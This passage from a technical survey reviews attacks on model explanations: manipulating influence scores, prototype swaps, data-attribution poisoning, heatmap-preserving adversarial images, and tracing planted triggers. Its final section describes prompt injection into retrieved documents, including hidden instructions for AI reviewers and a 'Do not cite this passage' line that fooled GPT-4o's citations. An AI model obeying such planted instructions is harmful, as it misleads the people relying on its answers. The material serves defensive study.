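where $f$ and $f_i$ are the embeddings of the input and the training example, and $r$ and $r_i$ are their residuals. The input's residual multiplies every score, so a change in the network's confidence makes all the influences larger or smaller without changing their order. To change the order, the attacker has to move the embedding. That takes only first derivatives of the network, so the corners of the ReLUs, which forced heatmap attackers to switch to softplus, are no obstacle.

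### How a small movement changes the ranking

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates and the class score depends only on the first. The inverse Hessian multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 100. Two training examples of the same class, with equal residuals, have embeddings A = (1, 0.1) and B = (1, −0.1). For a test embedding of (1, 0.02), the weighted product with A is 1 + 0.02 × 100 × 0.1 = 1.2, and with B it is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An attacker moves the test embedding to (1, −0.02).

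| Test embedding | A, with the inverse Hessian | B, with the inverse Hessian | A, without it | B, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.02) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| (1, −0.02) | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.998 | 1.002 |

B replaces A as the top citation, and the class score stays exactly the same because the first coordinate hasn't moved.

The order also flips without the inverse Hessian, but by so little that a slight difference between A and B would outweigh it. If A's first coordinate were 1.01, for example, A would stay ahead without the inverse Hessian (1.008 to B's 1.002) but still fall behind with it (0.81 to B's 1.2).

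A factor of 100 is plausible. In the last layer, the Hessian depends on the squares of the training embeddings. If most examples resemble A and B, with a first coordinate of about 1 and a second of about 0.1 or −0.1, the second derivatives differ by a factor of 100. *Natural Geometry of Robust Data Attribution* (2025) makes the same point more generally, that attribution gives heavy weight to directions in which the data vary little. Damping reduces the effect. With a damping constant of 0.1 and second derivatives of 1 and 0.01, the gap between A and B shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.04.

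### Roses and sunflowers

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the attack on their flower network, trained on 1,000 images, by altering 200 test images. At a perturbation size of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five, and the influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Slightly larger random noise, of size about 10, lowered the rank correlation only to about 0.8.

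An overlap of two images out of five is far more than chance would produce, since two unrelated rankings of 1,000 images would rarely share even one of their top five. The attack pushed down only the top three, which may be why some of the others stayed in the top five.

The citations for the sunflower photograph changed from three images of sunflowers and yellow petals to images of pink and red roses, even though the network became more confident that the photograph showed a sunflower. The formula allows this because training roses have residuals of the opposite sign, so a rose counts as support for "sunflower" whenever the product of its embedding and the photograph's, weighted by the inverse Hessian, is negative. In another example, the most influential image became one of the least influential. In a third, the ranking almost completely reversed, which would happen if a few heavily weighted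 coordinates dominated every product and all changed sign.

They also measured the angle between the direction that most changes the influences and the direction that most changes the prediction. The two directions were roughly perpendicular across the 200 images, as they had been for heatmaps, so an attacker can change which training examples are cited with little risk of changing the predicted class.

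The experiment covers only one network, two classes and one trainable layer, and the attacker knows the weights, the training images and the explanation method. An influence function for a whole network includes the gradients of earlier layers, which aren't simple multiples of the final embedding. Attacking those would again require second derivatives, and results on 200 flower photographs don't show how well that would work.

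There appear to be no published attacks that alter an input to change which training examples TRAK, EK-FAC or MAGIC cites. All three are vulnerable in principle because, for a single trained model, each scores a training example by multiplying the input's gradient by a vector that doesn't depend on the input. In MAGIC, for example, that vector records how the training example moved the final weights. More accurate scores therefore don't remove the vulnerability. TRAK's averaging over several models might weaken an attack, much as averaging along a path seems to help integrated gradients. On language models, the attacker would also have to replace whole words, so a single signed gradient step wouldn't work.

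### Attacks on prototype networks

Methods that cite similar examples depend on the input's embedding too. In the calculation above, B also replaces A as the nearest training embedding. Networks that predict from these similarities might seem safer, since a large enough change in the similarities should change the prediction.

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, showed that an attack can change a network's built-in explanation without changing its prediction. They attacked two networks with built-in explanations, both trained on images of digits. One, PrototypeDL, measures the distance from an image's embedding to 15 learned prototypes and combines the distances using fixed weights. The attack moves the image away from the prototypes of its own digit and towards the others, with a penalty if the predicted class changes.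 The table gives four of their examples, and in each the network predicted the correct digit both before and after the attack.

| Digit in the image | Nearest prototype before | Nearest prototype after | Nearest prototype of the correct digit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | a 2, at distance 0.23 | a 0, at 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 3 | a 3, at 0.28 | a 2, at 0.58 | 0.73 |
| 8 | an 8, at 0.47 | a 0, at 0.76 | 0.91 |
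| 5 | a 5, at 0.14 | a 0, at 0.51 | 0.78 |

A user who sees only the nearest prototype is told that the network classified the image as a 2 because it looks like a 0. The predicted class stays the same because the network adds up the distances to all 15 prototypes, and the nearest contributes only part of the total. In Soria and colleagues' penguin network, what was displayed also differed from what decided the class.

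Across the test set, the attack made images about as close to the prototypes of some wrong digit as to those of the right one. Zheng and colleagues report these distances but no success rate.

The other network, SENN, computes 12 "concepts" from the image and multiplies each by a weight that also depends on the image. It illustrates the concepts with training examples. Its designers had trained it to keep the weights stable. The attack mainly changed the concepts rather than the weights, so that a 9 got concept values close to those of a 2 while the network still classified it as a 9. Altered images were typically closer in concept values to an image of another digit than an unaltered image is to its nearest neighbour of the same digit.

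The permitted change was large, though. The limit was 0.3, or about 76 out of 255 on the usual 0-to-1 scale for such images, compared with 8 in the flower attack. A change of 0.3 is visible, even if the digit remains easy to read.

Someone with access to the model can also replace the examples it cites. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer, to recognise bird species. They then replaced its stored prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars and adjusted the network further. The table shows its accuracy on birds, averaged over five runs.

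| Underlying transformer | Prototypes from birds | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 83.6% |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.7% |

The altered network explained one correct prediction by matching a bird's eye to a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4. The explanation is faithful in a narrow sense, because the network does compute its score from that similarity. But it is very misleading about what the network learned from, since the layers that produce the embeddings had learned to recognise birds from pictures of birds. Prototypes taken from bird species outside the dataset would be harder to notice, because users would see plausible pictures of birds. Accuracy fell by only 1.6 to 4.8 percentage points with these prototypes.

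Their other attack changes the prediction as well. They fine-tuned PIP-Net, another prototype network, so that a small patch in the corner of a medical image switches the diagnosis. In one version the explanation stays close to the original, and in the other it shows convincing evidence for the wrong diagnosis. With the most easily attacked of the three underlying networks, the patch switched 91.0% of skin-lesion predictions in the first version and 97.3% in the second. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.1 points. On bone X-rays, the figures for the same network were 83.6% and 95.8%. This attack requires control over training, so it doesn't show what an outsider could do to a network trained without tampering. According to Baniecki and Biecek, Hoffmann and colleagues had already broken ProtoPNet's explanations in 2021 by altering only the input.

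### Tampering with the training data

Citations can also change because somebody has tampered with the training set. Koh and Liang used influence functions to find invisible changes to training images that would make the model misclassify a chosen test image. They attacked 591 test images separately and flipped 77% of the predictions by altering two of the 1,800 training images for each, and all but one by altering ten. They were trying to change predictions, while more recent attackers try to change the attribution scores, usually for money, because researchers have proposed paying the owners of training data according to those scores.

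A data supplier needs little knowledge to change which training examples are cited. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who contributes real examples with small changes and keeps their labels. One version of the attack requires only the ability to query an earlier version of the model. It works because, as described earlier, examples that the model fits badly tend to have large gradients and therefore high influence. The 100 highest-scoring training examples for each test input receive equal payment, so the attacker's share of the payment is also their share of the citations.

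| Model and data | Attribution method | Attacker's share, unaltered data | Attacker's share, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | influence function | 0.98% | 6.31% |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 1.12% | 6.68% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 0.95% | 1.76% |
| Multilayer perceptron, small digit images | Data Shapley | 1.12% | 2.18% |
| NanoGPT, Shakespeare | TRAK | 0.35% | 0.92% |

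Data Shapley averages an example's effect over many subsets of the training set. NanoGPT is a very small language model. In the three larger image tests, the attacker supplied about 1% of the training data. The share grew to between 1.9 and 6.4 times its original size.

The gain was smallest for ResNet-18, the deepest of the image networks, and part of it may not be due to the attack's design. Random noise of matching size also raised the share for ResNet-18, from 0.95% to 1.25%, but barely changed it for the other two models on which Wang and colleagues tried it. The altered images also gained places in the top 100 for fewer test images with ResNet-18, 56% compared with 98% for logistic regression.

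Their other version requires the attacker to know more about the developer's training procedure and the kind of data used. The attacker trains imitation models and alters the examples so that they score highly on those models. This raised the share to two to five times the original. Against ResNet-18, the attack worked almost as well when the imitation models used a smaller network, so the attacker does not need to know the exact architecture.

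These results are the closest to an attack on TRAK's citations. But the attacker changes the training set, and therefore the model, and gains citations across many predictions. An attacker who can alter only one input has a different and harder task.

Data sellers can also inflate memorisation scores, which measure how much more likely a model is to predict an example correctly if it trained on that example. In *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores*, Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi (2025) argue that new examples with high scores always exist if a model is accurate enough. They designed an attack that produces such examples and doesn't require knowing how the data marketplace computes the scores. However, a high score doesn't mean that an example will be cited for predictions on other examples, because the score only measures its effect on the model's prediction for that same example.

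Hospitals and other organisations sometimes train a model together without sharing data. Each participant trains on its own records and sends only the weight changes to a central server, which combines them and may assign credit to each participant. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which one of ten participants tries to raise its credit by adding synthetic images to its own training data, mostly from classes it lacks. The attacker needs a pretrained image generator and the shared model that the server sends to everyone. Credit here is a Shapley value for a participant's whole contribution, not a score for a single example or prediction.

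The attack raised the participant from last place to between second and seventh in all nine combinations of dataset and network. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the participant's share of the credit grew from 5.5% to 16.8%. Attacks adapted from Wang and colleagues were less effective. In one comparison, they moved a last-placed participant up to sixth and eighth, while the new attack moved it to fourth.

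Gao and colleagues describe the shared model's accuracy as essentially unchanged, but the differences ranged from a fall of 4.4 percentage points to a rise of 7.1. The rise may mean that synthetic images of missing classes improve the shared model, in which case some of the participant's extra credit is deserved and the scoring method is working as intended. The case for manipulation is stronger where the participant's rank rose and the model's accuracy fell, as happened for all three networks on pictures of clothing.

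### Tampering with the model

A developer who trains the model can choose weights that give the desired influence scores without changing the data. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, did this with a linear classifier on top of fixed image embeddings. For each of 50 randomly chosen training images, they tried to find weights that would make it the most influential image in the training set, measured by total influence over a set of test images.

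They succeeded for 64% of the images on CIFAR-10, 88% on a dataset of pets and 74% on one of everyday objects, while losing no more than three percentage points of accuracy. When larger losses in accuracy were allowed, the success rates rose to between 85% and 94%. Simply giving the chosen image more weight in training never made it the top-ranked image. The manipulation was less reliable when someone else computed the influences on different test images, but the chosen image was still likely to rank near the top.

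Yadav and colleagues prove that, for any *k* an attacker chooses, some datasets contain a training example that no logistic regression model would rank among the *k* most influential. The theorem doesn't establish how common such datasets are.

They also found a much simpler attack, which multiplies all the weights of a logistic regression by the same positive number. This leaves the predicted classes unchanged but changes the residuals by different proportions. Suppose the model classifies two training examples correctly with scores of 1 and 2. Their residuals are 0.27 and 0.12, a ratio of about 2.3. Tripling the weights makes the scores 3 and 6 and the residuals 0.047 and 0.0025, a ratio of about 19. The first example then looks far more influential relative to the second, even before counting the change in the Hessian. Anyone who monitors the predicted probabilities would notice the attack,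 since the first example's probability rises from 0.73 to 0.95.

Yadav and colleagues fed influence scores from such rescaled models into a procedure designed to make a second model fairer. The attack left the second model's accuracy similar but widened the gap between groups in how often they received a favourable prediction by up to 16 percentage points.

According to *FU-AUTHOR* (Keating, Torp and colleagues, 2026), ordinary further training can also change attributions. In the paper's scenario, a developer must pay the writers of 15 books but can use five others for free. The developer doesn't know which attribution method will determine the payments and can't query it. It trains the finished model further on the 15 paid books while making it worse at predicting the free ones. This makes the gradients smaller for the paid books and larger for the free ones, so credit moves to the free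 books.

On a NanoGPT model with 11 million weights, the authors' share fell from 72% to 26% under TRAK, but only from 72% to 60% under LoGra, an influence-function method designed for language models. Further training on the authors' books alone lowered the share only slightly, to 65% under TRAK and 67% under LoGra.

Keating and colleagues argue that the developer still gets the full value of the authors' work. The evidence is mixed. The attacked model kept the authors' style, and a language model matched its outputs to the right one of the 20 books 82% of the time, up from 67%. But the attacked model's accuracy at predicting the next character in unseen passages from the authors' books fell from 68% to 48%. At least part of the lower payment may therefore reflect that the model had become worse at using what it learned from them.

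## What explanations show when an input fools the model

When an attack changes the predicted class, a faithful explanation shows why the network gave the wrong answer, though the explanation may not make sense to a person. Suppose someone alters the sunflower photograph slightly and the flower network now classifies it as a rose. A faithful heatmap would highlight the pixels that raised the rose score, and faithful citations would identify the training images that led the network to associate those pixels with roses.

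Suppose a linear model takes 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.0001 or −0.0001, and predicts "rose" when its total score is above 0. A photograph scores −4. If an attacker moves every value by 8 in the direction of its weight, the score rises by 10,000 × 0.0001 × 8 = 8, to 4, and the prediction changes. Each pixel contributes 0.0008 of the rise, so a heatmap that correctly explains the change would be faint and even across the whole picture. A linear model's gradient heatmap is the same for every input, so it would not reveal the attack, although it would still correctly show how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

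*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that the patterns that fool a network may be ones it was right to learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues altered training images slightly so that a network assigned them to other classes, relabelled the images with those classes, and trained a new network only on these. Most of the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have carried patterns that do go with the classes, although people can't see them. If a network mistakes an altered image for a rose because of such a pattern, the right training images to cite are real roses that share it, but a reader comparing the pictures would see no connection.

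### Changing the class and keeping the heatmap

Ordinary label-changing attacks often disturb the heatmap, and some researchers hoped to catch the attacks that way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, tested what happens when the attacker controls the heatmap as well. Their attack, ADV², looks for an altered image $x$ that minimises

$$-\log f_c(x)+\lambda\,\|E(x)-m\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

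where $x_0$ is the original image, $f_c$ is the probability of the wrong class $c$, and $m$ is the heatmap that the attacker wants, usually the original one. The constant $\lambda$ balances the two aims.

They tried it on four explanation methods: the plain gradient; CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that adds up the grids of the last convolutional layer; MASK, which searches for the smallest area whose replacement with noise lowers the class score; and RTS, a second network trained to draw heatmaps. They attacked 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs for each of two classifiers, with a random wrong class as the target. The last two columns give the average change per pixel in the heatmap on ResNet-50, on a scale from 0 to 1.

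| Method | Class changed, ResNet-50 | Class changed, DenseNet-169 | Heatmap change, ordinary attack | Heatmap change, ADV² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.22 | 0.01 |

The success rates count only changed predictions, and the network's average confidence in those predictions was at least 0.98. The heatmaps were similar to the originals but not identical. The overlap between the old and new bright regions, divided by their combined area, averaged more than 0.5 for every method and more than 0.9 for RTS. On a competition-winning skin lesion classifier, this ratio averaged more than 0.62 for every method.

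A normal-looking heatmap can be faithful even when the predicted class is wrong, because it shows where the evidence is but not how the network interprets it. If a network classifies an altered image of a dog as a cat, the altered pixels of the dog's face may well be its evidence for "cat", and a heatmap highlighting the face would then be correct. A viewer therefore can't conclude from such a heatmap that the prediction is right.

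Heatmaps chosen at random give better evidence of a mismatch. Zhang and colleagues drew a bright patch of random shape and position for each image and made it the target heatmap. Their attack still changed the class in 99% to 100% of cases. With CAM, the new heatmaps differed on average by 0.04 from the patch and by 0.50 from the original heatmap. The gradient was harder to steer, with differences of 0.10 and 0.16. They conclude that each method captures only one aspect of the network's behavior, which lets an attacker control the class and the heatmap separately.

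That conclusion is strongest for RTS, which doesn't use the classifier once it has been trained, so the attacker is fooling two networks. It is less certain for CAM, whose heatmap adds up to the class score. If the heatmap highlights a random patch, the last convolutional layer holds most of its evidence for the class there, so the altered image may have made the network rely on the patch. Comparing heatmaps can't show whether it did, but covering the patch and rerunning the network would help.

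Integrated gradients somewhat limits these attacks because it is complete, so raising a class's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 must change the scores by at least 0.9 in total. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this bound that uses the original image as the baseline, but acknowledge that it may be too loose to prevent an attack. A change of 0.9 in the scores, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, is about 0.000006 per value, which is too little to see.

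An image designed to keep one method's heatmap normal usually didn't keep another's normal. Images made against the gradient method changed CAM heatmaps by 0.24, about as much as an ordinary attack did. A defender could therefore compare several methods, but an attacker who expects this can add all of them to the objective. The methods can also disagree on unaltered images, so a disagreement is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues also trained RTS to produce a different heatmap whenever ADV² had altered the image, and ADV² could then no longer keep RTS's heatmaps normal. This makes RTS better for detecting altered images, though they didn't try the training with any other method.

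Detectors of all kinds tend to do much worse against attackers who know about them. One common detector smooths the image and checks whether the prediction changes. It caught 99.0% of the ADV² images made against RTS, but only 3.4% after Zhang and colleagues included the detector in the attack. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretability is a Kind of Safety*, likewise describe most existing defences as open to counterattacks. Attackers also don't always need the model's weights. Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, changed the predicted class and kept the heatmaps similar using only the classifier's decisions.

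Vadillo and colleagues describe an attack that confirms a human error. When a doctor misreads a scan that the model would have classified correctly, the attacker alters the scan so that the model agrees with the doctor. A plausible heatmap would then give the doctor even less reason to look again.

### Neighbours at every layer

Training examples offer another way to check a prediction. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, take a trained network and find the 75 training examples whose embeddings are nearest to the input's at each layer. For every class $j$, they count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. Call this count $\alpha(x,j)$. To learn which counts are normal, they compute the same count for a calibration set of held-out images with known labels. The support for class $j$ is the share of calibration images whose count is at least as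 high:

$$p_j(x)=\frac{\#\{\text{calibration images with a count}\ \ge\ \alpha(x,j)\}}{\#\{\text{calibration images}\}}.$$

The classifier predicts the class with the most support, and that class's support is the prediction's credibility.

For example, a network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. Suppose 20 neighbours of a handwritten 6 have other labels, and 600 of 750 calibration images have counts of 20 or more. The credibility is 600/750, or 0.8. If an attack then makes the classifier answer "5", but 140 of the neighbours aren't fives and only 15 calibration images have counts of 140 or more, the credibility falls to 15/750, or 0.02.

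Papernot and McDaniel argue that an input that fools the model should lack this support. An altered 6 that the network classifies as a 5 still looks like a 6, so its neighbours should be mostly sixes in the early layers, but in some later layer they must become mostly fives. The table shows how often the ordinary network and the neighbour-based classifier were right after three attacks. One attack takes a single gradient step, another takes many small steps, and the last searches for a change with a small L2 norm that changes the class.

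| Data | Single step | Many steps | Small L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| House numbers | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| Traffic signs | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

The neighbours often recovered the right answer after the small L2 change, probably because that attack stops as soon as the class flips. They recovered it much less often after an attack with many steps. Most of the remaining errors had low credibility. On attacked traffic signs, credibility was usually below 0.5, while the ordinary network often assigned its wrong answers a probability above 0.9.

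Neighbours can also help to explain mistakes on inputs that are not adversarial. A well-known image network classified a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as a basketball. Papernot and McDaniel looked up the ten nearest training images within the predicted class. The search could only return basketball pictures, but the ones it returned showed players with a similar-looking ball in the air. When they cropped the ball out, the prediction changed to "racket", and the nearest images in that class showed tennis players on green lawns. The neighbours were a reason to try the crop, but the changed prediction is better evidence that the ball mattered.

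All three attacks in the table targeted the ordinary network. Papernot and McDaniel also tried an attack on their own classifier. This attack altered an image until the image's first-layer embedding resembled that of a single training image from another class. With pixel values from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 19.6% of the handwritten digits at an L-infinity limit of 0.3 and on 70.0% of the house numbers at a limit of 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous to people as well.

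Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, saw that this attack tries to do more than it needs to. The attacker doesn't have to match any particular training image, only to have enough neighbours from the wrong class. They therefore choose 75 training images $x_i$ of a nearby wrong class and minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{75}\sum_{\lambda}\sigma\big(\|f_\lambda(x_i)-f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2-\eta_\lambda\big),$$

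where $f_\lambda$ is the embedding at layer $\lambda$ and $\eta_\lambda$ is the typical distance to the 75th neighbour there. A training image either is a neighbour or isn't, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow. The function $\sigma$ replaces that hard rule with a smooth step from 0 to 1, much as softplus replaces the corner of a ReLU in attacks on heatmaps.

The table gives their results on MNIST. In the attacked rows, the credibility is an average over the attacks that succeeded.

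| Attack | Limit | Accuracy | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 98.83% | 0.66 |
| Match one image | L-infinity 0.2 | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Attract many neighbours | L-infinity 0.2 | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| Match one image | L2 of about 3.5 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| Attract many neighbours | L2 of about 3.5 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

An L-infinity limit of 0.2 lets each pixel change by up to 51 on the 0-to-255 scale, so the changes are visible but usually leave the digit readable. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy reached zero. Some of the L2 attacks changed what a person would read, for example by erasing part of the line that distinguishes a 6 from a 5.

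Rejecting every prediction with a credibility below 0.1 would stop most of the L-infinity attacks, but 28% would still get through when each pixel can change by up to 0.2, and 43% when the limit is 0.3. The same rule would lower accuracy on unaltered digits to 91.15%, which is poor for such an easy task. Sitawarin and Wagner weren't trying to raise credibility with their attacks, and they expect that simple adjustments would raise it. They still consider credibility a better warning sign than the network's own probabilities.

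In one example, an altered 6 that the classifier read as a 5 still had mostly sixes as neighbours in the first layer, but nearly all its neighbours in the last layer were fives. A system that cites only last-layer neighbours would therefore support the wrong answer with mostly fives. Those citations would be faithful, because the network does represent the image as it represents fives. The layer at which the neighbours change class is more informative, because it shows roughly where the network went wrong.

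### Comparing helpful examples with neighbours

Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, use an influence function to find the training images that most help or harm the network's prediction, then check how near those images are to the input in the network's embeddings. The most helpful images are usually close neighbours of an ordinary photograph but tend to be much further from an adversarial one. They train a logistic regression to distinguish the two cases using the distances and neighbour ranks of the helpful and harmful images.

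The results below are AUC scores, the chance that the detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 50%. FGSM is the single-step attack described above, PGD is the many-step attack, and CW is the small-L2 attack. JSMA changes only a few pixels, DeepFool repeatedly steps towards the nearest class boundary, and EAD is a variant of CW that limits the sum of the absolute changes.

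| Data | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | CW | PGD | EAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.96% | 99.50% | 99.32% | 99.5% | 98.31% | 95.09% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.96% | 97.50% | 77.17% | 96.51% | 96.60% | 74.86% |
| House numbers | 100% | 99.76% | 99.06% | 99.59% | 96.18% | 97.40% |

The detector beat or matched three others, including one based on Deep k-Nearest Neighbors, in 15 of these 18 tests. But each test used a detector trained on examples of the same attack. When Cohen and colleagues trained it only on FGSM examples, using the last embedding, its scores on the other attacks ranged from 87% to 99% on CIFAR-10 and from 70% to 93% on CIFAR-100.

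Nearly all the information came from one measurement, the distance to the most helpful images. On DeepFool attacks against CIFAR-10, that distance scored 99.79% alone and 99.82% combined with the other measurements. The method is slow because it has to compute the influence of the training images on every new input. Cohen and colleagues used only 10,000 of their 49,000 training images at test time to save computation.

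They then tested an attacker who knows how the detector works but not its learned weights. This attacker modifies CW to keep the altered image's embedding close to those of the training images most helpful for the original image. Detection accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%, and they conclude that the detector is robust to such attackers.

The test is too weak to support that conclusion. The detector measures the distance to the training images that help the new, wrong prediction, so an attacker trying to evade it should move towards helpful images of the wrong class, as Sitawarin and Wagner did with neighbours. The tested attack instead stays close to the images that supported the right class, which works against its aim of changing the class. The small drop shows that this evasion fails, but is little evidence of how a better-directed one would perform.

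### Tracing a planted trigger

When an input fools a model, usually nobody knows which training examples caused the error. An exception is when an attacker has poisoned the training data by planting a trigger in some of the images, as Tailor and colleagues did with their stamp. A faithful explanation of any prediction that the trigger causes ought to include those images.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tested this on three kinds of poisoning. BadNet puts a patch in the corner of the image. The frequency trigger spreads an invisible pattern over the whole image. Witches' Brew tries to make the network misclassify a chosen test image by invisibly altering training images while keeping their correct labels. For CIFAR-10, they poisoned 500 images (1% of the training set) and gave each attribution method one misclassified test image to explain. Each cell gives the share of poisoned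 images that the method flagged, followed by the share of flagged images that were poisoned.

| Poisoning | TRAK | EK-FAC | Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 93.6%, 1.9% | 67.1%, 2.8% | 99.1%, 17.6% |
| Frequency trigger | 70.6%, 1.4% | 100%, 2.9% | 100%, 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 49.8%, 1.0% | 17.4%, 0.8% | 19.4%, 3.3% |

EK-FAC found every image with the frequency trigger, but only by flagging about 17,000 images, a third of the training set. TRAK did no better than random choice on Witches' Brew. Both methods had also done badly on Tailor and colleagues' stamped images.

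Δ-Influence uses the same EK-FAC scores but measures how they change when the misclassified image is altered. It gives the image a random label, then blurs, rotates or recolours it, and recomputes the influence of every training image. The poisoned images supported the wrong answer through the misclassified image's label and trigger, so their influence should fall each time. The influence of clean images shows no consistent trend. The method flags a training image if its influence drops sharply for nearly all the altered copies. Even so, more than four in five flagged images were clean.

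The practical test is to remove the flagged images, retrain the network and try the trigger again. In tests of three attacks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, removing the images that Δ-Influence flagged reduced the trigger's success rate to below 5% in all six cases, while removing those that plain EK-FAC flagged did so in three.

Results on the Witches' Brew attack make it unclear which poisoned images a faithful method should find. Δ-Influence flagged about 2,900 CIFAR-10 images with a precision of 3.3%, finding 19.4% of the poisoned images. Removing the flagged images stopped the attack completely, while removing only the other 80.6% of the poisoned images left its success rate at 100%. Li and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned images did almost all the damage. If so, a faithful method should miss most of the poisoned images. However, the first removal also included about 2,800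 clean images, while the second included about 400 poisoned images and no clean ones. Removing 2,800 random clean images along with those 400 would show whether removing clean images helped stop the attack.

The methods flag poisoned images more precisely when they use more misclassified examples. On Imagenette, a small set of larger photographs, Li and colleagues combined the results for ten images with the BadNet patch. This raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49.0% to 67.2% for Δ-Influence, and from 22.1% to 26.6% for plain EK-FAC.

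### Tracing an injected instruction

A language model often answers from documents that someone else wrote, and an attacker can hide an instruction in one of them. According to a Nikkei investigation, researchers from 14 universities hid instructions in their papers for AI reviewers to write only positive reviews. Because the cause of the model's output is in the input, feature attribution is the method for tracing it, with whole passages as the features. As with poisoned images, the tester knows which passages the attacker planted.

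In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) inserted five copies of an instruction to give a particular wrong answer into documents of about 11,000 words. They then divided the documents into 100-word passages. In a separate test, they planted five passages containing false information in a database from which the model retrieved 50 passages per question. Each method selected the five passages it ranked as most responsible for the model's answer. The table shows the share of these that were planted and the time per answer, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model.

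| Method | Injected instructions (MuSiQue) | Time | False information (NQ) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 6% | 9 s | 11% | 2 s |
| Asking the model to cite | 22% | 2 s | 74% | 1 s |
| Each passage alone | 94% | 4 s | 87% | 2 s |
| Removing one passage | 17% | 192 s | 24% | 33 s |
| Sampled Shapley values | 68% | 456 s | 82% | 152 s |
| LIME | 72% | 411 s | 83% | 180 s |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 s | 89% | 144 s |

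Removing one passage at a time fails because four other copies of the instruction remain, just as the leave-one-out effect misses duplicate training examples. Measuring how likely the answer is with each passage alone avoids this problem and is about a hundred times faster than TracLLM on the injected instructions. However, it misses most passages that produce the answer only in combination. In one test, one passage stated that Bob's favourite phrase was "No idea", and another contained an instruction to answer with Bob's favourite phrase. Scoring each passage alone found 14% of such passages, while TracLLM found 95%.

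TracLLM saves computation by scoring passages in groups. To find five passages among 200, it scores ten groups of 20, keeps the best five groups, splits each in half and repeats until every group is a single passage. It scores each group in several ways, including Shapley values, and keeps the highest score. For the Shapley values, it averages only the largest fifth of a group's measured contributions, because a passage may matter only when certain others are present.

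Wang and colleagues tested whether the passages TracLLM identified had caused the model's answer by deleting them. With three injected instructions per document, attacks on three datasets succeeded 77% to 96% of the time before the deletion and at most 3% of the time after five passages were removed. For attacks that used false information on NQ, the success rate fell from 50% to 7%, close to the 5% rate at which the model gave the wrong answer without any attack.

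Asking the model for citations takes little computation, but an attacker can also give the model instructions. GPT-4o correctly identified 88% of the false passages on NQ, but only 50% after Wang and colleagues added "Do not cite this passage" to each of them. TracLLM doesn't rely on the model's citations. Wang and colleagues prove that it finds all the responsible passages in two cases: when any one of them is enough to produce the answer, and when the answer appears only if all of them are present. The proof assumes that Shapley values are computed exactly and that the search is for at least as many passages as are responsible. Real answers may not fit either case, so the proof doesn't rule out an attack designed to avoid being traced.

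*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is a faster method that uses attention weights. It scores a passage by the attention from the answer to the passage's few most attended words, since averaging over every word would dilute the signal. Attention also spreads across repeated copies of an instruction, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on random subsets of the passages and averages the results. On the HotpotQA dataset, 95% of the passages it identified were planted, compared with 80% for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per answer, while TracLLM took more than 100. It also withstood an attack that the researchers optimised to evade it.

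This success doesn't mean that attention weights measure contribution faithfully in general. An injected instruction that determines the whole answer is an unusually strong cause, and the test only measures whether it ranks near the top. Both methods also start from an answer that someone already considers wrong, so they help investigate an attack after it has been noticed.

When defenders can't access the attention weights of the model that produced an answer, Wang, Geng and colleagues suggest running AttnTrace on an open model such as Llama 3.1 8B. This may well locate a hidden instruction. A person can then read the instruction, delete it and query the original model again to see whether the answer changes. Without that test, the open model's attention weights are only indirect evidence of what led the original model to its answer.

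## Whether an unstable explanation is unfaithful

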